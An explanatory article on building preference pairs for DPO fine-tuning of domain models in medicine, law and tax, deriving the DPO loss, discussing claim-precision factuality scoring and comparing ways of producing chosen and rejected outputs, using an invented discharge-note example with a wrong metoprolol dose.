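# Building preference pairs for domain-specific fine-tuning, and whether training on them makes models more factual

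## Preference pairs, the training loss and the meaning of factuality

Domain-specific fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general language model to one field, such as medicine, law or tax. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Fine-tuning changes the numerical weights that produce those probabilities. One common method uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training on many pairs makes the model more likely to write text like the outputs marked as better and less likely to write text like the others. People or programs mark the pairs, and their criterion may be accuracy, clarity or nothing very definite. It is therefore an open question how far the trained model states more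 true things and how far it only writes in a style that tends to be marked as better.

### The usual order of training

Preference training is normally the last of three stages. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical models, sets out the sequence. The first stage is continued pretraining, in which the model goes on predicting the next token, as in its original training, but on text from the field. The medical model EHR-R1 trained on 3.5 million patient records at this stage. Continued pretraining is optional, and developers should sometimes skip it. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra pretraining made a model worse at predicting text from the field it was meant to learn.

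The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects prompts with good answers, from experts or a stronger model, and trains the model to reproduce the answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) reasonably describe this as mimicry in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. Because SFT uses only good examples, a developer cannot use it to show the model that something is a mistake. It also gives every token in an answer the same weight, whether it is part of a drug dose or the word "and".

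Preference training uses bad examples as well as good ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method discussed here, raises the probability of outputs marked as better relative to those marked as worse, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Savage and colleagues followed the standard procedure and started DPO from their best SFT model.

The main alternative to training on fixed pairs is online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new outputs and a scoring function rewards each one. With DPO, the model generates no outputs during training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, so it learns only from the outputs already in the pairs.

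Not everyone follows this order. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work from an open model that already followed instructions. They first ran DPO to change the model's values, then continued pretraining on a 200-billion-token dataset, then ran two more rounds of DPO and finally online reinforcement learning. They left out a separate SFT stage because, they argue, it changes a model's behaviour too aggressively and makes it forget. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) adapts a base model to medicine by reinforcement learning alone, using 20,000 samples, though it too reports that most specialised models still use multi-stage training.

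### One preference pair

In an invented example, a hospital writes a discharge note when a patient goes home. The prompt contains an instruction to summarise the note for the family doctor, followed by the note itself. The note lists metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, at 25 mg twice daily. The model produces two summaries.

> **Short summary.** Pneumonia, treated with antibiotics. Home on metoprolol 25 mg twice daily.

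> **Long summary.** This 71-year-old woman came into hospital with pneumonia and received intravenous antibiotics. Her oxygen levels had returned to normal by the third day, and she went home. She should continue metoprolol 50 mg twice daily, see her family doctor in two weeks and have a repeat chest X-ray in six.

Everything in the long summary matches the note except the dose, which is double the right one.

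An annotator sees the prompt and both summaries and records which is better. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, the record consists of the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. It doesn't include the annotator's reason, how much better the chosen output was, or which sentence decided the choice. A doctor who checks the doses against the note will choose the short summary. An annotator in a hurry may well choose the long one, because it reads better and seems more thorough. Their records would contain the same three texts, with the chosen and rejected summaries swapped.

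### From a choice to a loss

To learn from such records, DPO needs an assumption about how choices come about. It borrows one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people pick the higher one. Write x for the prompt, c for the chosen output, r for the rejected output and s for the score. Then

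P(c preferred to r) = σ(s(x, c) − s(x, r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) stress in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that nobody observes the scores. They are whatever values would explain the annotators' choices, so if annotators reliably prefer fluent text, fluent text has a high score.

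Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate s and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. DPO reaches the same goal without the second model, by a piece of algebra. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an output y after the prompt x. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability under the reference model, the frozen copy, which is normally the SFT model. The penalised goal is to make the average of

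s(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

as large as possible, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The model that achieves this has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the score gives

s(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

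Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and in the gap Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that both models can supply. Call log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) the log-ratio of an output: how much more likely, on a logarithmic scale, training has made it. The margin M is the log-ratio of the chosen output minus the log-ratio of the rejected output. The DPO loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

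L = −log σ(β · M).

The loss for a preference pair is small when the model being trained, used as a scorer, would have confidently predicted the annotator's choice. Training averages this loss over all the pairs.

In a numerical example using the discharge-note pair, the annotator chose the short summary and β is 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. Partway through training, the short summary's log-ratio has risen to +2 and the long summary's has fallen to −3.

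| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen output | 0 | +2 |
| Log-ratio, rejected output | 0 | −3 |
| Margin M | 0 | 5 |
| β · M | 0 | 0.5 |
| σ(β · M) | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |

The short summary has become about seven times as likely as it was, and the long one about one-twentieth as likely. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, it would be the same with log-ratios of −1 and −6, where both summaries have become less likely, the rejected one more so. A wide margin also doesn't guarantee correct answers. In *MedLLM* (2026), a study of a very small medical model, DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy barely changed.

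β determines how large a margin is enough. At a β of 0.1, the margin M has to reach 10 before β · M equals 1, while at 0.5 it only has to reach 2. With a higher β, the pressure to widen the margin therefore eases sooner, and the model stays closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses 0.1 by default, *EvidenceRL* (2026) used the same value for a medical and a legal model, and Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. DPO also takes longer than SFT: on the same hardware, Savage and colleagues needed about 50 minutes for a thousand steps of SFT on summaries and about 160 minutes for a thousand steps of DPO. This is roughly the difference one would expect, since each DPO step needs the probabilities of two outputs under two models.

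### What one step of training changes

The gradient of the loss is the list of directions in which changing each weight would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For DPO it is

∇L = −β · σ(−β · M) · [∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x)].

Because of the two terms in the bracket, a step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected output. The factor in front of the bracket scales the step. At the start of training, M is zero and σ(0) is one half, so with β at 0.1 the factor is 0.05. At the later point in the table it is about 0.038, because the model already separates the pair better.

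The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the factor of 0.05 applies to every token in both summaries. Training pushes the tokens of the short summary up and those of the long summary down. The formula doesn't single out the dose, so along with the incorrect "50", training also pushes down the normal oxygen levels, the visit to the family doctor and the repeat X-ray, all of which are true.

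Pneumonia appears in both summaries, so the push up from one partly offsets the push down from the other, and if two outputs open with exactly the same words, the pushes on those words cancel completely. True statements that appear only in the rejected output get no such offset. This problem can shrink over thousands of pairs. If rejected outputs repeatedly contain wrong doses while everything else about them varies, the push against wrong doses accumulates and the rest averages out. But if rejected outputs are also consistently longer, the push against length accumulates too. And if the hurried annotator had chosen the long summary, the same formula would have made the wrong dose more likely, along with the good prose.

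### Factuality, faithfulness and style

The false dose in the long summary involves two separate issues, faithfulness and factuality. An output is faithful if a given source, here the discharge note, supports its claims, and factual if those claims are true. A summary that fails on one usually fails on the other, and 50 mg fails on both if the note is right.

Faithfulness and truth can differ, though. Suppose the ward doctor doubled the dose on the last morning and nobody updated the note. The short summary is then faithful but false, while the long one is unfaithful but happens to be true. A summary that adds that metoprolol can cause dizziness is also unfaithful if the note never mentions it, even though the claim is true of the drug.

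People who build checking tools have to decide how to treat such cases. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model (a language model that scores or compares outputs) to check clinical claims against a clinician's own summary. A claim that gives a different value or drug counts as contradicted. A claim that the summary does not mention counts as not addressed, even if it is plausible. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared the narrative part of real patients' discharge summaries with the rest of each patient's record. The doctors who wrote the original narratives had also talked to the patient and read notes from other wards that the dataset lacked, so a true statement could lack support in the record.

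For general knowledge there is no such obvious source, so researchers pick one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) argues for this openly, asking whether a source that users trust supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true in some global sense. It used Wikipedia as the source. A manual check of 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported found one where Wikipedia itself was wrong and inconsistent. Most so-called factuality scores therefore measure faithfulness to a source that stands in for the world. This is a sensible compromise, though the scores are only as good as their sources. It is reasonable to keep speaking of factuality when the source is broad, like Wikipedia or the web, and of faithfulness when it is the document in the prompt.

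Style is everything that can change while the claims stay the same, including length, format, tone, confidence and wording. An editor could correct the dose in the long summary without changing its style, or turn the short one into flowing sentences without changing its claims. But a difference in length or confidence can also involve a difference in claims. The long summary is longer partly because it is wordier and partly because it gives the family doctor more information, and only the wordiness is style. A brisk or warm tone is style, but "may have had pneumonia" is a different claim from "had pneumonia". The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* count a claim as contradicted if it hedges what the clinician stated outright.

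The two notes in the discharge-note pair differ in length, fluency, amount of detail and dose, and the annotator's single mark covers all four differences. Real medical pairs have the same problem. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) observes that medical reports heavily mix important findings with clinically irrelevant variations in wording, and that plain DPO does not separate the two. When style differs more consistently than fact across pairs, the model can learn mostly style.

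### Counting correct claims

To find out whether training has made a model more factual, one needs a measure that ignores style. The usual one is claim precision, the share of an output's checkable claims that are correct:

claim precision = correct claims / all checkable claims.

The short summary contains four claims (pneumonia, antibiotics, going home and the metoprolol dose), all correct, so its precision is 100 per cent. The long summary can naturally be divided into ten claims, nine of them correct, so its precision is 90 per cent.

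Min and colleagues gave the measure its best-known form. They asked models for short biographies and averaged the precision over all the people the model agreed to write about. Sentences were too coarse a unit to score, because a sentence by the early 2023 version of ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A language model therefore first splits the text into short statements with one piece of information each. A checker then searches the source for relevant passages and decides whether they support each statement.

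The search greatly affects the checker's estimate. Human annotators put the precision of claims by InstructGPT, an older model, at 42.5 per cent. ChatGPT put it at 82.1 per cent when judging the same claims from memory, and at 47.6 per cent when given passages from Wikipedia. A checker without a source tends to accept what sounds plausible, so it may miss a wrong dose in a fluent summary.

Later scorers still extract claims and check them, but they carry out these steps differently. As *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises them, SAFE searches the web for each fact, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and VeriFastScore trains one smaller model to extract and check all the claims in about a single pass. A scorer used in online reinforcement learning needs to be fast because it must judge every new output. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's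 time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

Chung and colleagues built the closest tool for discharge notes. It splits both the summary and the patient's whole record into simple statements, retrieves the statements from the record that are relevant to each claim in the summary, and has a judge model label the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one of their examples, 27 of the 30 claims in a model-written summary were supported. One of the three that failed was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. Nursing notes showed that they had done it for a procedure, which a reader could not have known from the summary alone.

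Claim precision has weaknesses that matter for training. It gives every fact equal weight because Min and colleagues assume that all facts are equally important, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their scorer, lists the same assumption. A wrong dose therefore lowers the long summary's score exactly as much as a wrong age would. Precision also doesn't measure what an output leaves out, so it can rise simply because a model outputs fewer claims.

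Splitting a text into claims is mostly accurate, but the number of claims depends on which model does the splitting. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 extracted claims, in which one misstated the original text and 13 made no sense without their context. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split the same clinical notes, and some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. If a finer splitter found 26 claims in the long summary instead of ten, the one wrong dose would leave it with a score of 96 per cent instead of 90. Comparisons between models therefore need the same splitter throughout, and even then list-like text may split differently from long sentences.

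Min and colleagues found that their automatic scorer could come within two percentage points of the human score for a whole model. But the checker that judged single claims best did not always give the closest overall score, because it tended to err by accepting unsupported claims, while a weaker checker's mistakes cancelled out. That cancelling is fine for ranking models, but it doesn't help decide which of two summaries of the same note should be the chosen output.

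Human checkers are not a firm standard here either. In Chung and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed on 88.5 per cent of the claims in model-written summaries, but on only 34 per cent of the claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Part of that drop comes from the selection, since one dissenting vote is enough to include a claim. But agreement would have stayed high if the clinicians had generally recognised the same errors.

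## How the two outputs in a pair are produced

DPO trains a model on whatever distinguishes chosen outputs from rejected ones across many pairs, so it matters how the two outputs are produced. If doctors write all the chosen summaries and a model writes all the rejected ones, every pair differs in authorship, even when the rejected summary has no factual error such as a wrong dose. Developers produce pairs in five main ways, and each gives the model something different to learn besides the facts.

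### Several samples from the same model

A language model picks each token partly at random, so ten runs on the discharge note would give ten different summaries, perhaps seven with metoprolol at 25 mg and three with 50 mg. A developer can score the ten and pair a good one with a bad one. These are called on-policy pairs, and they take little work to produce because nobody has to write the summaries.

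Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, built pairs this way for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each famous person, they had the model write several biographies, measured the claim precision of each with FActScore, and paired every two whose scores differed. This gave about 2,700 pairs per model. Other developers score the samples differently, for instance by how well they match a radiologist's report.

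Because the same model wrote both texts, their styles don't differ consistently at first, but ranking them can introduce a difference. Claim precision ignores omissions, so the chosen outputs may be shorter or vaguer. Yuan and colleagues considered the risk that a model trained on biographies might answer a question about Einstein's contributions with "his insights are unparalleled", which no checker can mark as false.

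The chosen output also can't be better than the model's best sample. If all ten summaries give the dose as 50 mg, no pair can favour 25 mg. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent output unchanged if that output never appears in the pairs. This can't hold exactly for a real network, because all outputs share the same weights, and training against "50" in one summary may well raise the probability of "25" in another. Still, nothing in the loss directly raises the probability of an answer that is missing from the pairs.

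Some developers add on-policy text to pairs from other sources. Pan and colleagues tried this with rejected outputs, using Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. When the chosen outputs were good, a 10 per cent share of on-policy data raised the model's score from 34.5 to 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with another model's. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell slightly, from 58.6 to 56.7.

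### An expert's text against the model's own output

Where experts have already written good texts, a developer can use those as chosen outputs and the model's attempts as rejected ones. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a model that expands a doctor's brief spoken findings into a full report in Chinese. After SFT, the model wrote a report for every set of findings in the training data, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 5. Each report that scored below 3 for accuracy or completeness became a rejected output, with the original hospital report as the chosen one. This produced 1,804 pairs, with a larger share of rare diseases and ambiguous cases than the SFT data, because the model already handled easy cases well.

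Hao and colleagues give an example of a mistake they wanted to remove. A doctor mentions an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then "size 8.6 x 4.6". Another doctor would know from the numbers that this is the size of the gallbladder, but the model may attach it to the stones. A pair built on this case contains the right correction, along with every other difference between how the hospital's doctors write and how the model writes. The original report may well also include details that the doctor never dictated, since the spoken findings average 31 Chinese characters and the finished reports 283. Training towards such a report can reward the model for making up details.

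The preference stage seems to have helped. On 1,311 real cases, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average accuracy score rose from 4.62 to 4.82 and completeness from 4.78 to 4.82, while structure, clarity and conciseness moved by 0.01 at most. One would hope for this pattern, but structure and clarity were already so close to 5 that they had little room to rise. A more serious problem is that Hao and colleagues did not try another round of SFT on the same 1,804 hospital reports, so the improvement could have come from the chosen outputs alone.

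A second theorem by Pan and colleagues makes this a real possibility. They consider chosen outputs that stay fixed, written by people or by a stronger model, and rejected outputs that the model samples afresh at every step. The factor σ(−β · M) in the DPO gradient is close to one half while β · M is small, so

∇L ≈ −(β/2) · [∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x)].

If r is a random sample from the model, the average of ∇log π(r|x) is zero because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. A change in the weights that raises the probability of some outputs must lower that of others. This leaves −(β/2) · ∇log π(c|x), which is the gradient of SFT on the chosen outputs, scaled down. The next term in the approximation only penalises drift from the reference model.

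Pan and colleagues then compared the two methods using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. This form of DPO scored 58.0 on TruthfulQA and 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Further SFT on the chosen outputs scored 57.1 and 35.8, while the starting model scored 46.8 and 12.7. SFT therefore achieved most of DPO's gain without using any rejected outputs.

The ultrasound pairs don't quite fit the theorem, because Hao and colleagues kept only low-scoring reports as rejected outputs. These aren't random samples, so their average push on the model isn't zero. Training on them therefore still pushes the model somewhat away from its typical errors, and from anything else that low-scoring reports have in common.

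### A stronger model's output against a weaker one's

A developer without expert texts can take the chosen outputs from a large model and the rejected ones from a small one. The chosen output is usually the more accurate of the two, since stronger models make fewer mistakes. But the outputs will also differ in length, layout, vocabulary and tone in nearly every pair.

How much this matters follows from another result of Pan and colleagues. Suppose the chosen outputs for a prompt come from a distribution p_c and the rejected ones, independently, from p_r. Two texts a and b then turn up with a as the chosen output at a rate of p_c(a) · p_r(b), and with b as the chosen output at a rate of p_c(b) · p_r(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predictions match these rates. That happens when each output's score is log[p_c(y) / p_r(y)], up to a constant, which makes the fully trained model

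π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [p_c(y|x) / p_r(y|x)]^(1/β).

When a stronger model writes all the chosen outputs and a weaker one writes all the rejected ones, the score measures how much more typical a text is of the stronger model than of the weaker one. This holds even if no one's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

In an invented example, the stronger model gives the right metoprolol dose in 95 per cent of its summaries and the weaker one in 85 per cent. The stronger model starts 90 per cent of its summaries with a heading, and the weaker one 10 per cent. If the two traits are independent, a right dose scores log(0.95/0.85) = 0.11 and a wrong one log(0.05/0.15) = −1.10, a difference of 1.21. A heading scores log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and its absence −2.20, a difference of 4.39. The heading therefore counts more than three times as much as the dose. With β at 0.1, the exponent would multiply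 both differences by ten, though in practice training stops well before the model reaches this limit.

### A draft against its corrected version

Correcting a draft should avoid this problem if the editor fixes only the dose in the long summary and leaves its style alone, but automatic correction usually changes more than the error.

An early example is *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), in which the model writes one sentence, lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers and occupations, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers the questions from memory or from a web search. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model revises that detail. If there is no evidence either way, the model rewrites the whole sentence, and if the new sentence still can't be confirmed, it adds a "not sure" warning. It finishes these steps before starting the next sentence, so that one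 mistake doesn't lead to others. The corrected text may differ from the draft in what it talks about and how much it hedges, as well as in the facts.

Kang and colleagues proposed pairing corrected texts with their drafts, but in the training experiment they paired each corrected biography with 20 separate, uncorrected samples about the same person. The two texts in a pair could therefore differ in any way that two independent attempts might. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 such pairs and compared it with versions trained with other kinds of chosen output.

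| Chosen outputs | Claim precision after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% |
| The model's own samples, the better-scoring of two | 45.4% |
| Biographies corrected from memory | 47.3% |
| Biographies written with search, uncorrected | 50.2% |
| Biographies corrected with search | 52.8% |
| Biographies written and corrected with search | 53.9% |

Every kind of chosen output helped, and those made with search helped most, but more accurate outputs didn't always help more. Biographies the model wrote with search and left uncorrected had a precision of 79.4 per cent, slightly above the 76.9 per cent for those it wrote without search and then corrected with it. Training on the corrected ones still worked better. With search at both stages the model reached 86.4 per cent, and training captured only about a third of that improvement. This is unsurprising, since a model without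 search can't recall a date of birth it never learned. The comparison also measures only precision, so some of the gain may come from leaving out doubtful details.

### A correct text against a copy with errors

Developers can also start from a good text and damage it. The original becomes the chosen output and the damaged copy becomes the rejected one. This needs no checker, because the developer knows where the errors are. The two texts also stay close in style. They are identical up to the first error, so the training updates for those words cancel exactly. After the error, the same words follow different text, so their updates cancel only approximately.

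Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, had ChatGPT damage discharge instructions from an American hospital database. A fuller study followed a year later. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as editors and had them work in two directions, damaging doctors' summaries and improving the drafts of a small model. The editors had two operations:

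- To damage a summary, they added phrases that accurate diagnosis and treatment records do not require, and omitted phrases that such records do require.
- To improve a draft, they added required phrases and omitted unnecessary ones.

In both cases, the editor listed its edits before writing the new summary. The instructions allowed at most five extra words and specified equal numbers of additions and omissions, a sensible precaution against teaching the model to prefer a certain length.

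Most of the damaging edits that Mishra and colleagues call "hallucinations" don't make anything false. In the short summary of the discharge note, such an edit might remove the metoprolol dose and add the day the patient's oxygen levels returned to normal. Every claim in the damaged copy would still be true, so its claim precision would still be 100 per cent. An editor can create a false statement by omitting "high" before "fever" and adding "mild", but the instructions mainly call for phrases from the note itself. The pairs are therefore better suited to teaching a model what to include than to teaching it to get doses right.

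A doctor and two medical students checked the edits on ten examples. They judged that 72 per cent of GPT-4's omissions did real damage, compared with 35 per cent of its additions. They preferred the damaged copy to the original 7 per cent of the time, so these pairs mostly had the right text as the chosen output. They preferred GPT-4's improved version to the original draft only 27 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5's 33 per cent. Ten examples are very few, but they suggest that most of the "improved" pairs had the wrong text as the chosen output.

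The training used 5,000 notes and two models that were small even then, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion. Mishra and colleagues compared SFT with DPO and with SALT, a loss that treats the words two summaries share separately from those found in only one. They measured the overlap of medical terms with the doctor's summary, had GPT-4 score factual consistency from 1 to 10, and asked two medical students to compare 50 summaries with those of the SFT model. These are the results for summaries that GPT-4 had damaged:

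| Model and training | Medical-term overlap | GPT-4's score | Students' preference over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SFT | 31.8 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2, DPO | 34.8 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2, SALT | 36.5 | 4.60 | 72% |
| Llama-2, SFT | 35.5 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama-2, DPO | 36.8 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama-2, SALT | 37.5 | 6.82 | 74% |

The results all favour the same conclusion, but not all are convincing. If the students made 50 comparisons, 60 per cent is 30 wins, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. Summaries also score higher on all three measures if they include what the doctor included. The students and GPT-4 both had instructions to look for missing as well as incorrect information. The models may therefore have learned to leave out less without making fewer false statements.

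More precise edits seem to have worked better. GPT-4 changed few words, while GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, and training on GPT-3.5's pairs brought smaller gains on nearly every measure. The pairs with improved drafts helped GPT-2 but left Llama-2 clearly worse than SFT alone. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a weak model's drafts were too simple for Llama-2 to learn from. Annotators also rated those corrections poorly, which may be part of the explanation.

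### When a program inserts the errors

A program can insert errors at almost no cost, but they may be much too easy to spot. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, a paper mainly about measuring false citations in legal answers, reports an experiment of this kind. Ovcharov took 2,244 Ukrainian court decisions from 2024, each with at least three citations of legislation, and made one pair from each. Both texts followed the same fixed template. The chosen one had the decision's real citations, and in the rejected one a program had corrupted a citation in one of these ways:

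- It replaced the article number with another from the same legal code.
- It moved the citation to a different code, for instance from the civil to the criminal code.
- It replaced the article number with one between 9000 and 9999, which no Ukrainian code uses.

Ovcharov trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 1,795 of the pairs and tested whether it could tell apart the two outputs in each of 224 other pairs. Its accuracy over three runs was 99.7 per cent, with one mistake in each of two runs and none in the third. Accuracy passed 95 per cent within the first 30 of 339 training steps.

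Ovcharov now rejects the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the method can substitute for human oversight, because the model could have solved most of the task without knowing any law. In about a quarter of the pairs, the wrong citation has an impossible number, which the model can recognise by its length. In another half, the name of the code doesn't fit the standard wording around it. How quickly the model learned also suggests that it used such shortcuts.

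The remaining quarter, where the program swapped articles within a code, should have been harder, but the model got almost all of these right too. This is probably because courts cite a few articles constantly and most of them rarely, so a randomly chosen replacement will usually look unusual. Ovcharov didn't test whether the model would cite the right article when writing its own answers, but recommends doing so, and also recommends using harder errors, such as a neighbouring article in the same chapter or a provision that was no longer in force.

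Keeping the two texts nearly identical removes most differences in style, but the model can still learn to recognise traces left by the program that made the errors.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) built pairs that avoid both problems, though for a model that checks facts rather than writing texts. The model splits a long answer into claims, searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Zheng and colleagues looked for cases where it had found enough evidence but still given a wrong label. The rejected output was the model's full record of its work, and the chosen output was a copy with only the wrong labels corrected. The errors were therefore the model's own, and the two outputs otherwise had the same claims, searches, evidence and wording.

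They also balanced the direction of the corrections, with 405 of the 794 pairs changing "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 doing the opposite. If every pair had changed "supported" to "unsupported", the model could have succeeded by calling everything unsupported, much as Ovcharov's model could succeed by avoiding four-digit article numbers. Because the corrections go both ways, neither word reliably marks the chosen output, and the model has to use the evidence.

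The training loss covered only the labels. DPO on these pairs lowered the share of unsupported claims that a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly accepted from 38.5 to 34.2 per cent, and raised its overall score from 71.8 to 72.3. Two other models showed similar shifts. The preceding SFT stage had a much larger effect, lowering the same model's share from 96.7 to 38.5 per cent, but the gains from DPO are hard to explain as a change of style. A developer could balance drug doses in the same way, by including as many notes where 50 mg is right and 25 mg wrong as notes where the reverse is true.

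### Which pairs to keep

Developers can usually generate more pairs than they need, and so have to decide which ones are worth training on. Pan and colleagues tested whether the quality of the chosen or of the rejected output matters more. They collected five answers to each prompt, from public datasets and from other models, and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. They then trained Tulu 3 on different combinations. With about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, the results were:

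| Chosen output | Rejected output | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen output largely determines the result. One reason is that, in their formula, the fully trained model depends on the ratio p_c / p_r. Changing the rejected outputs therefore has little effect if it only affects texts that were unlikely to be chosen outputs anyway. For example, making rejected summaries absurd adds little if they are already clearly bad.

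The AlpacaEval 2 results support the conclusion well. Going from low to best chosen outputs adds 10.7 points, while going from high to worst rejected outputs adds 2.9. On TruthfulQA, the same changes add 6.1 and 3.5 points, so rejected outputs matter more there than the general conclusion suggests, although nearly all of their effect comes from the very worst ones. On a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, TruthfulQA scores hardly changed with any combination of chosen and rejected outputs. These experiments measure quality by a reward model's score, which may reflect style as much as truth. It would be risky to assume that the same proportions apply to medical facts.

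Researchers disagree about how far apart in quality the two outputs should be. Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues (2024) and Gou and Nguyen (2024) in favour of large gaps, and Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and Xiao and colleagues (2025) in favour of moderate ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how developers widen the gap, since picking the best of many samples also gives a better chosen output. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects and found that better chosen outputs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held about constant, while a wider gap with the same chosen outputs raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4.

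Those scores measure general quality. A year earlier, Yuan and colleagues studied gaps in factuality. They sorted their biography pairs into three equal-sized groups by the difference in claim precision, then trained Llama-2 on each group. The model trained on the middle group, where the differences were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, did best on questions about other subjects. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that a large gap measured against an outside source may have little to do with what the model itself knows.

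Training Llama-2 on more pairs did not keep making it more factual. Claim precision in biographies and in explanations of other topics soon levelled off, while accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply as the number of pairs grew. Training also had mixed effects on Llama-3. After DPO on the biography pairs, its claim precision in new biographies, the task it was trained on, rose from 86.4 to 91.9 per cent. But its accuracy on questions with a false premise, where the right response is to point out the mistake, fell from 82.9 to 56.0 per cent.

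Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to the model learning too little from the pairs. In Llama-2, training changed almost three times as many word choices in biographies as in explanations of other topics. But learning too little doesn't explain the false-premise result, because a fall of 27 points means that Llama-3's behaviour changed a great deal, in the wrong direction.

To remedy this, they added about 2,000 pairs that each concerned a single fact. They split the biographies into short statements and asked the model several times whether each one was true. If its answers varied, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Llama-3's average over the four tests was 78.2 before any preference training, 72.6 after DPO on the biographies alone, and 76.2 when these pairs were added.

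## How human annotators choose, and what models learn from their choices

However the developer produces the two summaries of the discharge note, someone has to mark one as the chosen output. A human annotator's choice depends on the question they are asked, the documents and time they are given, and how much medicine they know. The developer sets these conditions, which can determine whether the summary with the wrong dose is chosen or rejected.

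### The question, the sources and the time

A developer can ask annotators which summary is better overall, or which is more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked paid online workers both kinds of question. One group rated outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be with the response. Another group answered yes or no to whether each error on a list was present, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

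Workers earned 30 pence for rating a pair of outputs and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half rating a pair and less than three minutes checking one, which left very little time to look up the facts in both texts.

Annotators also need a source to check claims against. Without the discharge note, they can notice that the two summaries disagree about metoprolol, but can only guess which is right.

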